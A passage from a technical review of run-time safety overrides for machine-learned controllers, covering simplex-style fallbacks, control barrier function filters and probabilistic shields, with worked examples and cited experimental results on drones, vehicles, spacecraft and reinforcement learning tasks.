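These times also give a rough estimate of utilization. Suppose that slower flight explains the whole delay, and that the fallback flew a share x of the course by distance:

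10(1 − x) + 24x = 14

This gives x = 4/14, or about 29% of the distance. Flying that part at the fallback's speed takes 6.9 seconds, or 49% of the 14-second flight, so utilization would be only about 51%. If the drone also lost time braking and speeding up at each switch, the fallback's share was smaller.

In a much longer test, the drone then flew between random points in the city for 104 simulated hours, covering about 1,505 kilometres. The fallbacks took control 109 times, or about once an hour, and the unverified components controlled the drone for more than 96% of the time. The short course presumably forced more fast turns near obstacles than the average patrol did. An engineer who knew only the 96% figure would badly underestimate the delay on a route like the short course.

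The drone also crashed 34 times during the long test, roughly once every three hours. Desai and colleagues report that in every case the switching rule had selected the fallback, but the computer did not run it in time for the drone to recover. Their proof assumes that the fallback runs at least once in every interval, which the ordinary operating system in the test did not guarantee. They believe that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when programs run, would prevent such crashes, but they did not test one.

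It is unclear whether the 109 takeovers include the 34 that ended in a crash. The failure rate for takeovers is 31% if they do and 24% if they don't. Either way, the paper's conclusion that the drone was safe without much loss of performance holds only for a system with better timing. The researchers did not fly the same 104 hours without the override, so the number of crashes it prevented is also unknown.

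### Retraining while the fallback is in command

Returning control to the learned controller does little good if it soon repeats its mistake, so Phan and colleagues retrain the network during interventions. While the fallback runs the machine, the network keeps proposing actions, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation predicts where each action would have led, and the training program penalizes those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

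The rover had to reach a target across a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in command for 70,974 control steps in those runs, an average of 156 steps each. By comparison, a whole run with the network alone averaged 139 steps. The fallback probably stayed in command so long because it stops, turns in a random safe direction and drives until it is clear of obstacles, whether or not that brings it closer to the target.

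Those interventions provided about 71,000 training updates. The next table shows how the network performed at several stages, each time from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Would have triggered a takeover | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
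| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

The rover became safer at every stage, but for a while it ran out of time more often. Only the final network was better on all three measures. Continuing the original training for another three million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, which suggests that the situations around a takeover are especially useful for learning. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table gives little evidence of how the rover would perform on unfamiliar ground. The tests also ran the network without the fallback and ended each run when the fallback would have taken over, so they show that takeovers would become rarer, but not how much faster the rover would finish with the fallback in place.

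For the artificial pancreas, the researchers stopped the initial training early to get a poor controller. The fallback switched off the insulin in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the next 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. The average total reward, which measures how close blood glucose stayed to its target, rose by a factor of 2.9. Most of that increase came from longer runs. The test stopped a run at the first unrecoverable state, so the original network averaged 217 steps and the retrained one the full 500. Reward per step rose by about a quarter.

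In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues applied the same approach to a small electricity grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The controller had to keep the voltage from the solar panels within 3% of 480 volts. A neural network brought the voltage close to its target in 84.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 115.7 for the conventional controller that served as the fallback. The fallback never took over in 100 ordinary runs, so the override did not reduce performance in them. Even permanent use of the fallback would have slowed each correction by only about 31 milliseconds.

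The switching rule relies on a barrier certificate, a function h of the grid's state. Wherever h is positive, the fallback can keep the voltage within its limits. The rule predicts h one control step ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the fallback if the result is not positive. A test measured how early the rule switches, using a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The rule switched to the fallback after an average of 127.4 steps, and without it the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. Each step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so the switch came only about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

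Command returns to the network when h is at least m times h's current change per step, which makes h unlikely to reach zero within m steps. The grid's other limits must have a similar margin. To provoke takeovers, the researchers searched from 100,000 starting states for small disturbances that would make the network fail, and found five. The fallback prevented a violation in all five. It kept command for an average of 8 steps when m was 2, 13 when m was 3, and 18 (under 0.06 seconds) when m was 4.

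Retraining worked better when the fallback kept control for longer. With m at 2, which gave the quickest return, the retrained network still failed on some of the five disturbances. With m at 3 or 4, there was more time for training, and the network then handled all five. Retraining also cut its average response time on ordinary runs from 81.1 to 70.2 milliseconds. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a slightly longer intervention can improve the result if the system uses the time to learn.

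### When the only fallback is to stop

The microgrid's fallback carries on with the task, whereas the one in *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) brings a driverless car to an emergency stop. The car's machine-learned perception is unverified, so a simple, verified geometric program also looks for obstacles, using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the lidar program identifies as dangerous, the car brakes to a halt. The program is certain to detect an obstacle x metres away if the obstacle is at least kx + b metres tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. From this, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

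The lidar program has no lane information, so it can stop the car for an obstacle that is not in the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* measured this effect in a driving simulator in May 2026. The researchers recorded a learned driving system's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present to simulate a failure to detect it. They placed the obstacle either in the car's lane or in the next lane, where it was harmless, and ran each combination ten times.

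| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 |
| Full stop as the only fallback | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 |
| Fallback with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 |

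The override prevented every collision, but beside a harmless obstacle it reduced route completion from 100% to 10%. The improved version takes lane positions from the learned system. It still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything farther away. Completion rose to 70%, but the car still took about 44% longer than without the override because releasing the throttle slows it down.

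The completion rates are low partly because the researchers ended each run once the car had come to a full stop after emergency braking, so the learned system never regained control. The 10% therefore measures how often the car avoided such a stop. A car that could set off again would have lost some time rather than the rest of the route, although a car that stops in traffic also obstructs others. Each case also had only ten runs, so the 95% confidence interval around a result of 70% is about 35% to 93%.

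*Synergistic Simplex* proves that an override can use lane information from the learned system if the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other's output. This seems to break the basic rule that an override should not depend on what it protects against, but when only the obstacle detector fails, the override still has correct lane information and the original guarantee holds. The proof excludes any output that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault could then cause errors in both the learned system and the override.

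If both detectors fail, the override that uses lane information gives weaker protection than the original. Suppose a lane fault and an undetected obstacle each have a 50% chance of causing an unsafe plan, and a lane fault also has a 50% chance of misleading the override that uses lane information. With both faults present, the risk of an unsafe outcome is 75% without an override, 50% with the original and 62.5% with the version that uses lane information. Such double faults may be more common than the proof implies, because in the experiment a single neural network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so a bad image could plausibly have spoiled both. The researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

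A further improvement gives the learned system a chance to replan before the car brakes. The override sends the obstacle's location to the route planner and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and stops otherwise. The driving system in the main experiment could not accept this information, so the researchers tested the change in another simulator with a different planner. With an obstacle in its own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%), compared with none in the main experiment. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the override would have braked. However, the planner sometimes started a lane change early by itself, and the study reports no runs in that simulator without replanning requests, so it is unknown how much of the 74% came from those requests.

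## Safety filters that adjust an action instead of replacing it

Stopping completely in response to a slightly unsafe command sacrifices a lot of performance. A safety filter corrects the command instead, so the learned controller can continue its task. Engineers call such filters "minimally invasive", but they can still reduce performance considerably because most of them minimize the change to each command and ignore the loss over the whole task.

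### The barrier condition

Most filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action, and α is a positive number engineers choose. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also shrinks to zero, so h never becomes negative. After t seconds, h is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value.

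When the learned controller proposes an action u_p, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the action u that minimizes ‖u − u_p‖², subject to the barrier condition and the motor limits. If u_p already satisfies both, the machine carries it out unchanged. For a single obstacle and unlimited motors, the solution is a simple formula. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, shows that the correction in this case is a push directly away from the obstacle, just strong enough to meet the barrier condition, with no need for a fallback controller.

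### One number sets the delay

Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a wall and its learned controller commands it to approach at 3 metres per second. For simplicity, assume the robot can change speed instantly. Let h be the distance d to the wall. Then dh/dt is minus the speed, and the barrier condition limits the speed to αd.

Without a filter, the robot is 0.1 metres from the wall after 0.97 seconds and then hits it. With α at 5 per second, the speed limit stays above 3 m/s until the robot is 0.6 metres away. The robot covers the first 2.4 metres in 0.8 seconds, then slows down and takes another ln(6)/5, or 0.36 seconds, to reach 0.1 metres, for a total of 1.16 seconds. With α at 1 per second, the limit slows the robot from the start, and the same trip takes ln(30), or 3.40 seconds.

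| α (per second) | Time to reach 0.1 m (s) | Hardest braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.97 | – |
| 10 | 1.01 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 3 |

All four filters prevent the collision, but the delay ranges from 0.04 to 2.43 seconds. A high α shortens the delay, but two properties of real machines rule it out.

One limit on α is that a computer issues commands at intervals and the machine holds each command until the next. A robot at distance d from the wall that drives at αd for T seconds covers a distance of αTd, so it hits the wall if αT is more than 1. At ten commands a second, T is 0.1, so α cannot exceed 10. With α at 20, a robot 0.15 metres from the wall could still drive at 3 m/s, which would carry it 0.3 metres before the next command. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*,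 warn that this gap between continuous-time theory and sampled control can cause poor performance and safety violations on real hardware.

The other is limited braking. To follow the speed limit, the robot must decelerate at α times its speed, which is the last column of the table. If the robot can brake at only 3 m/s², a filter with α at 5 lets it drive at full speed until it is 0.6 metres from the wall, but it needs 1.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 2.3 m/s. With this choice of h, the highest safe α for this robot is 1.

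Much of the resulting delay comes from the choice of h, though. With the same brakes, a robot that drove at full speed to 1.5 metres and then braked as hard as possible would reach 0.1 metres in 1.24 seconds instead of 3.40. A barrier based on stopping distance, h = √(2ad) − v, comes close to allowing this, where a is the available deceleration and v the speed. This barrier is positive only if the robot can still stop, so it describes the recoverable set. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) uses this form for spacecraft with weak thrusters, after subtracting the worst-case acceleration from orbital motion from a.

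### Filters that predict

For more complicated machines, engineers may be unable to write down a suitable h. The filter can instead predict a backup trajectory. In every control period, it simulates what the fallback controller would do over the next few seconds and calculates how a small change now would shift each later point on that path. It then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition at every point checked. The fallback seldom has to take over, since the filter uses it mainly to confirm that a safe path still exists. Checking more points extends the guarantee further into the future but takes longer to compute.

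Another alternative is the predictive safety filter. It adapts model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The filter searches for sequences of actions that keep the machine within the limits throughout and end in a region where a simple controller can hold it. Among these, it chooses the sequence whose first action is closest to the proposed action.

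*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) proves that if the filter finds a plan at the start, it will find one at every later step. This is because removing the first action from the old plan and adding one action from the simple controller to the end always gives a valid new plan. The proof holds as long as the model's errors stay within a known bound.

### Four overrides on one docking task

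Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues compared replacing an action with adjusting it on the same simulated task in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). A 12-kilogram spacecraft started 9.85 kilometres from its target, with at most 1 newton of thrust along each axis. The safety rules limited its speed to 10 metres per second along each axis, and also set a limit on total speed that fell as it approached, reaching 0.2 metres per second at the target. An aggressive conventional controller that ignored these limits stood in for the learned controller.

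The researchers built two versions of each override, one that used a formula for the recoverable set and one that predicted the fallback's path over the next five seconds. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest override.

| Override | Test for safety | Relative computing time | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Formula | 1.00 | Moves along the limit |
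| Correcting | Formula | 3.25 | Slows early and never touches the limit |
| Switching | Predicted path | 11.31 | Chatters |
| Correcting | Predicted path | 13.33 | Looks the same as correcting with a formula |

All four methods kept the spacecraft safe. Compared with switching, correcting the action by solving an optimization more than tripled the computing time when a formula was available, but added only 18% when the override had to predict a path anyway. The choice between a formula and a prediction therefore affected computing time more than the choice between switching and correcting.

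The first override probably behaved smoothly largely because of its unusual fallback, which calculates the thrust that keeps the spacecraft exactly on the limit, much as a filter would. The switching override that chattered had a more typical fallback, which steered towards a parking orbit and so worked against the docking controller. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where computing power is scarce and correcting for real operations. But they measured neither docking time nor fuel use, so their comparison does not show which override reduces mission performance least.

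The relative times are also a poor guide to whether a filter is fast enough. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later tests of filters for spacecraft inspection, most configurations always took less than 2 milliseconds on processors suitable for spacecraft.

### What the corrections cost

Rahmadiansah measured the effect on a simulated drone that had to follow a path running straight through obstacles. Its commands set acceleration, which affects position only indirectly, so the barrier condition needs a second derivative and two tuning numbers:

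d²h/dt² + (α₁ + α₂)·dh/dt + α₁α₂·h ≥ 0

With one obstacle, the filter raised the drone's typical distance from its moving target point (the root-mean-square error) from 0.05 to 0.91 metres, and the applied command differed from the proposed one 26% of the time. With three obstacles, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.75 metres, and the commands differed 41% of the time. The 41% includes commands that exceeded the acceleration limit.

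The unfiltered drone is a poor baseline for these increases because it flew through the obstacles. With one obstacle, the target point passed about 1.6 metres inside the forbidden zone, so any safe drone had to be at least that far from the target at that moment. The filtered drone's largest error was 2.6 metres, so at most about a metre of it could have been avoided.

The tuning numbers mattered far less here than in the wall example. Raising both from 1.6 to 2.4 in the three-obstacle test reduced the error by under 3%, because most of the error came from the detour. It also cut the smallest clearance from 2.3 millimetres to 0.16, a margin that even a tiny sensor error would exceed on a real drone. The target's speed had a larger effect. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.6 times the standard speed increased the error from 0.62 to 0.95 metres and the share of commands the filter changed from 36% to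 52%.

How often filters act also varies in physical tests. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter checked an operator's commands to a real humanoid robot. It changed 8.45% of eligible commands in one arrangement of the equipment and 26.78% in another. According to the paper, these rates partly reflect how long the robot spent near the boundary, so they do not measure how hard each task was. The filter's optimization succeeded all 180 times it ran, taking about half a millisecond on average and 2.49 milliseconds at most. The robot's control loop still overran its 20-millisecond period in 461 samples, for reasons other than the solver.

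### When no correction is enough

The optimization is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, when no available action satisfies every condition at once. In Rahmadiansah's three-obstacle test, this happened at 352 time steps when the drone's acceleration was limited to 0.5 m/s². The program then applied the original command, reduced to the acceleration limit, and the drone flew 1.4 metres into a forbidden zone. Raising the limit to 0.75 m/s² removed every infeasible step and kept the drone safe.

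The failed run also had the lowest tracking error across the acceleration limits tested, at 0.40 metres compared with 0.75 to 0.83 metres for the safe runs. Comparing the filters by tracking error alone would therefore suggest that the one that failed reduced performance the least.

Safety requirements can also conflict with one another. Dunlap and colleagues (2023) simulated five spacecraft inspecting another, using 2,000 different starting arrangements. A single filter controlling all five kept them safe in every case, but giving each spacecraft its own filter kept them safe in only 90.95% of cases. All the failures involved a rule meant to stop a spacecraft from facing the Sun when it pointed its sensor at a neighbour. Each filter relied on the neighbours being able to move away at full acceleration, but the other limits they had to obey sometimes prevented this. Without this rule, the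 separate filters succeeded in every case.

In the same study, switching suited one requirement, the fuel limit, better than filtering did. A filter cannot enforce this limit by restricting thrust, because the spacecraft may need that thrust to avoid a collision. The researchers therefore used a fallback that moves the spacecraft to a parking orbit before the fuel allowance runs out.

A common remedy for infeasibility is to relax the barrier condition while keeping the motor limits, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes. The filter then always returns an action, but the action may be unsafe. Engineers can sometimes rule out infeasibility in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify a region of states in which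 a solution always exists. The tests also help to choose a tuning parameter and identify conflicts that no tuning can remove, but they apply only to linear systems.

A solver may fail to find a solution even when one exists. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, note that general-purpose solvers do not directly distinguish such failures from problems that have no solution. For filters with a single safety condition, they provide an exact feasibility test and a method that examines at most 2n points for a machine with n control inputs.

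### Why filters chatter

A filter that considers only the next command tends to keep the machine at the boundary, where chattering starts. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* shows that this can happen even with a very accurate model. It addresses this by minimizing the corrections over several future steps together, using a simulation of what the learned controller would propose at each step.

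In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the new version cut the commands' rate of change by up to 73% compared with the one-step filter. It also cut the largest correction by up to 52% and the overall size of the corrections by up to 25%. Computing time rose by 7% when the filter counted two steps and by 60% when it counted ten.

The filter intervened more often when it looked further ahead, because it made small corrections early. Ranking filters by intervention rate would therefore penalize the smoother one. The method also requires simulating the learned controller, so it would not work for a human pilot.

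Chattering can also occur when the barrier condition fails to restrict the command in some states. Suppose a cart with position x and speed v must keep x² + v² below 1, so the barrier function is h = 1 − x² − v². When the cart is at rest, the motor has no immediate effect on v², so the barrier condition permits any command. If the cart is at rest at x = 0.95 and the controller commands an outward acceleration of 10 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the cart reaches x = 1.0 with a speed of 1. This makes x² + v² equal to 2, far above the limit. The filter can react only at the next step, when its correction is harsh and too late to keep the cart within the limit.

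*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes this problem and tests remedies on real drones. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several barrier functions to keep the filter from becoming inactive and calculates how often it has to run. In its drone experiments, this reduced chattering and safety violations.

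### The smallest correction and the smallest loss

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would immediately take the machine out of the largest possible recoverable set. Such a filter never intervenes unnecessarily, but it intervenes as late as possible, when the machine may need a large correction or a long series of them.

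*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for a simulated drone flying past two spherical obstacles. It compared an ordinary barrier filter, a predictive filter that minimized corrections over 15 steps, and a new filter that uses a neural network to estimate how much correction is still to come from any given state. The total correction in the table is the squared change to the acceleration command, added up over 90 steps and averaged over 100 flights.

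| Filter | Mean total correction | Mean computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Predictive filter, 15 steps | 83.8 | 24.97 |
| Barrier filter with learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.31 |

One flight shows how the new filter reduces the total correction. The first command was safe, so the ordinary filter left it unchanged, which the network estimated would add 2.04 to the eventual total. The new filter immediately made a correction of 0.72, which reduced the estimated future correction by 0.70, so the estimated total barely rose. By the end of the flight, the new filter's corrections totalled 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the ordinary filter, and the drone's closest approach to an obstacle was 0.217 metres instead of 0.062.

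The filter enforces the barrier condition regardless of what the network estimates, so a bad estimate can waste effort but cannot make the filter allow an unsafe action. The network was trained and tested on the same two obstacles, and the filter had an exact model of the drone, so the saving might be smaller in other settings.

These results show that making the smallest correction at each step does not always give the smallest total. They do not show that a smaller total improved performance on the task, because the drone reached its goal with every filter and the total of squared corrections does not measure flight time or energy.

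Some corrections harm the task more than others of the same size. Suppose a command becomes safe when extra braking x and extra steering y add up to at least 2, and the task loss is (9x² + y²)/2 because braking harms the task more than steering. The nearest safe command has x = y = 1 and a loss of 5. Using x = 0.2 and y = 1.8 instead makes the correction 28% larger but cuts the loss to 1.8.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, build this kind of weighting into the filter. They learn from data how quickly long-term performance falls as the action moves away from the best one in each direction, and penalize changes more heavily in directions where it falls faster. They prove that the weighted filter picks the best safe action if performance falls exactly according to a quadratic formula like the one above. In simulation, a drone using the weighted filter followed its path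 more closely near obstacles than one using the ordinary filter, with similar computing time.

However, their measure of long-term performance assumes that the filter will not alter any later action. Autenrieb and colleagues' filter takes future corrections into account but treats all corrections of the same size as equally bad for performance. To minimize the performance loss over the whole task, a filter would have to account for both future corrections and how much each correction reduces performance.

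Even that filter would be limited by the controller it corrects. *FAITH* (2026) points out that a fixed controller can be suboptimal once a filter changes its actions. Rahmadiansah's drone kept steering toward a target point inside the obstacles, so the filter had to push it away each time. A controller that had learned to fly around the obstacles would have needed little correction.

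## Shields computed from a model of discrete decisions

A safety filter can slightly reduce an acceleration, but some decisions are discrete, such as whether a robot turns left or right at a junction or whether a valve opens or closes. For these, engineers use a shield, which blocks the unsafe options in advance. To build one, they need a model of the machine and its surroundings to work out how dangerous each option is.

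### Markov decision processes

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It lists the states the machine can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the machine got there. If a robot on a wet floor tries to move north, the model might give it a 90% chance of moving north and a 10% chance of slipping east. A controller trained by reinforcement learning starts without these probabilities.

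Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers can build a shield from a model that omits every feature irrelevant to safety, which can make the model much smaller. For example, the model for a delivery robot's shield has to include the stairs but not the contents of the parcels.

### Assuming the worst

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield ignores probabilities and treats safety as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move. One of their test problems was a water tank, which *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. The tank holds 100 litres and must never be full or empty. At each step, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres and a closed valve lets in none, while 0 or 1 litre drains away. To protect the valve, the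 controller must also wait three steps between changes.

Suppose this means a newly opened valve stays open for three steps. In the worst case the tank gains 6 litres in that time, so the shield has to block opening the valve when the level is 94 litres or more. A newly closed valve could lose the tank 3 litres before it can open again, so the shield blocks closing it when the level is 3 litres or less. If the valve is already open and the level reaches 98 litres, the shield blocks leaving it open.

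For larger systems, a program marks the states that break the safety requirement and works backwards from them. It marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the recoverable set, and the shield allows any action that cannot lead out of it.

The resulting guarantee is absolute if the model includes everything that can happen. But a strict shield treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a certain one, so if every available action on an icy path carries a tiny chance of a fall, the shield blocks them all.

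### Allowing a small risk

In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues introduced a version that uses the probabilities. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, build on it, and Pranger and Könighofer's software automates the calculation. It has four steps:

1. For each state, find the lowest probability of a violation that any way of acting could achieve over a chosen number of future steps.
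2. For each action, average these probabilities over the states it could lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. The result is the action's risk.
3. Allow every action whose risk is no higher than a threshold.
4. If no action meets the threshold, allow only the least risky.

As a formula, the risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, m(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from there, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose an action takes a robot into a corridor with 90% probability and to the top of a staircase with 10%. Even if the robot then acts as safely as possible, it has a 0.1% chance of an accident from the corridor and a 5% chance from the staircase. The action's risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, so a shield would allow it with a 1% threshold but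 block it with a 0.5% threshold.

Könighofer and colleagues also use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. A shield could, for instance, allow any action up to twice as risky as the safest. This threshold always leaves at least one action, but it doesn't limit the absolute risk when every option is dangerous.

### What a threshold costs

Suppose a robot can take a short path that earns 10 with a 2% risk of losing everything, or a long path that earns 7 with a 0.1% risk. The expected reward is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 for the short path and 0.999 × 7 ≈ 7.0 for the long one. A shield with a 1% risk threshold blocks the short path, which reduces the expected reward by 29%.

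In return, the shield lowers the risk of an accident by 1.9 percentage points. If an accident also does damage worth D, on top of the lost reward, the shield is worthwhile when 0.019 × D exceeds the 2.8 points of reward it takes away. D therefore has to be at least 148, almost 15 times what the short path earns.

With so few options, the performance loss changes in jumps. Any threshold between 0.1% and 2% has the same effect, and a threshold of 2% or more causes no loss. Below 0.1%, neither path qualifies, so the shield allows the long path because it is less risky, and tightening the threshold further makes the robot no safer.

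The threshold also limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole mission. The calculation assumes that the machine will act as safely as possible after the current action, and it ignores risks the machine has already taken. A robot could therefore take a 0.9% risk of an accident a hundred times, passing a 1% threshold each time, and have a 60% chance of at least one accident overall.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the controller a risk budget for the whole run. Each action uses up part of the budget, and the shield blocks any action that would exceed what is left. With a budget of 1%, the robot could take the 0.9% gamble once but not twice. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the shield allows exactly the policies that keep the total risk within the limit. Any remaining loss of reward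 comes from the safety requirement itself or from errors in the model.

### Too many states to check in advance

The number of states multiplies with every moving object. One robot on a grid of 100 squares has 100 positions, but five robots have 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations. According to Könighofer and colleagues, Jansen's team needed about six hours on a notebook computer to calculate a shield that looked 10 steps ahead in a comparable setting. The calculation included only one opponent, although the test had four.

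Könighofer and colleagues instead calculate the shield while the machine is running, and only for states it could reach soon. They tested this on a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first or cut the other off. A snake chooses its direction only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing. The opponent moves in the meantime, so the program must consider every position it could reach. When the opponent commits to a direction, the program can update the result.

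The researchers timed 200 calculations for each lookahead. Up to 17 steps, even the slowest took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was under a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. Computing time grew exponentially with the lookahead but hardly at all with the length of the snakes, although longer snakes have far more possible configurations.

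The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so it suits only machines that can safely wait at a decision point. A factory robot whose tasks last minutes could look 30 steps ahead, but a car on a motorway cannot stop and wait. Like a switching rule with a fixed horizon, the shield can detect a danger too late, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the longest distance between two decisions.

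### When the probabilities are unknown

Engineers rarely know the exact transition probabilities and have to estimate them from data. The simplest estimate is the observed frequency, but if a robot has crossed a wet floor ten times without slipping, the estimated risk of slipping is zero. Several designs from 2026 instead use a range for each probability and calculate the risk from the worst values in the range.

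How much data this takes depends heavily on the statistical method. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) after N observations, where δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the range. With δ at 0.1%, an action that has caused no accidents in 100 trials could still have a risk as high as 19.5%. Bringing the margin below 1% would take about 38,000 accident-free trials. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an exact method for count data, which would need only about 760.

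Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields built from observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were few. Shields built from probability ranges met that level whenever the researchers could construct one. They earned low rewards with few samples, but their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities as samples increased. In one Pacman variant, the ranges from small samples were too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. Each measured safety rate came from only 15 episodes per run, so the evidence that violations are rare comes mainly from the proof.

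Galesloot and colleagues applied a shield to offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. Their program removes risky actions before it calculates the policy. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the average reward of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the amount of data. On Frozen Lake, where a robot crosses a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies didn't reach it either, and they also took unsafe actions. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods generally earned similar rewards.

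### Shields that adapt during learning

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that start with almost no information about transition probabilities and improve while the controller learns. Engineers must specify which transitions are possible, and the program estimates how likely they are. By default, it recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

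A cautious shield can prevent the learning it depends on, because it blocks unfamiliar actions that might be dangerous and the controller never collects the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the controller try a random action in 5% of steps, whether or not the shield would allow it. This means the shield no longer rules out dangerous actions during training, but when they limited the random actions to permitted ones, the controller missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

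Two of the environments show how lookahead affects the result. At the crossroads, the controller chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger appears late, and then follows its choice for 100 steps. In the gravity task, it visits checkpoints around a gravity well, and the later ones are riskier. The risk threshold was 5%, and the table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
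|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer gave the same result as no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the shield blocked the risky road, and the reward fell by 46%.

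In the gravity task, the controller's reward without a shield was 30.35, but 99.2% of episodes were unsafe. A shield with the true probabilities reduced the reward to 19.86 and unsafe episodes to 4.5%. The adaptive shield, which had to learn the probabilities, was about as safe with 100 steps of lookahead, but the reward fell to 8.27. Of the 22.1 points lost, 10.5 therefore came from shielding itself and 11.6 from having to learn the probabilities.

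### Where shields raised reward and where they lowered it

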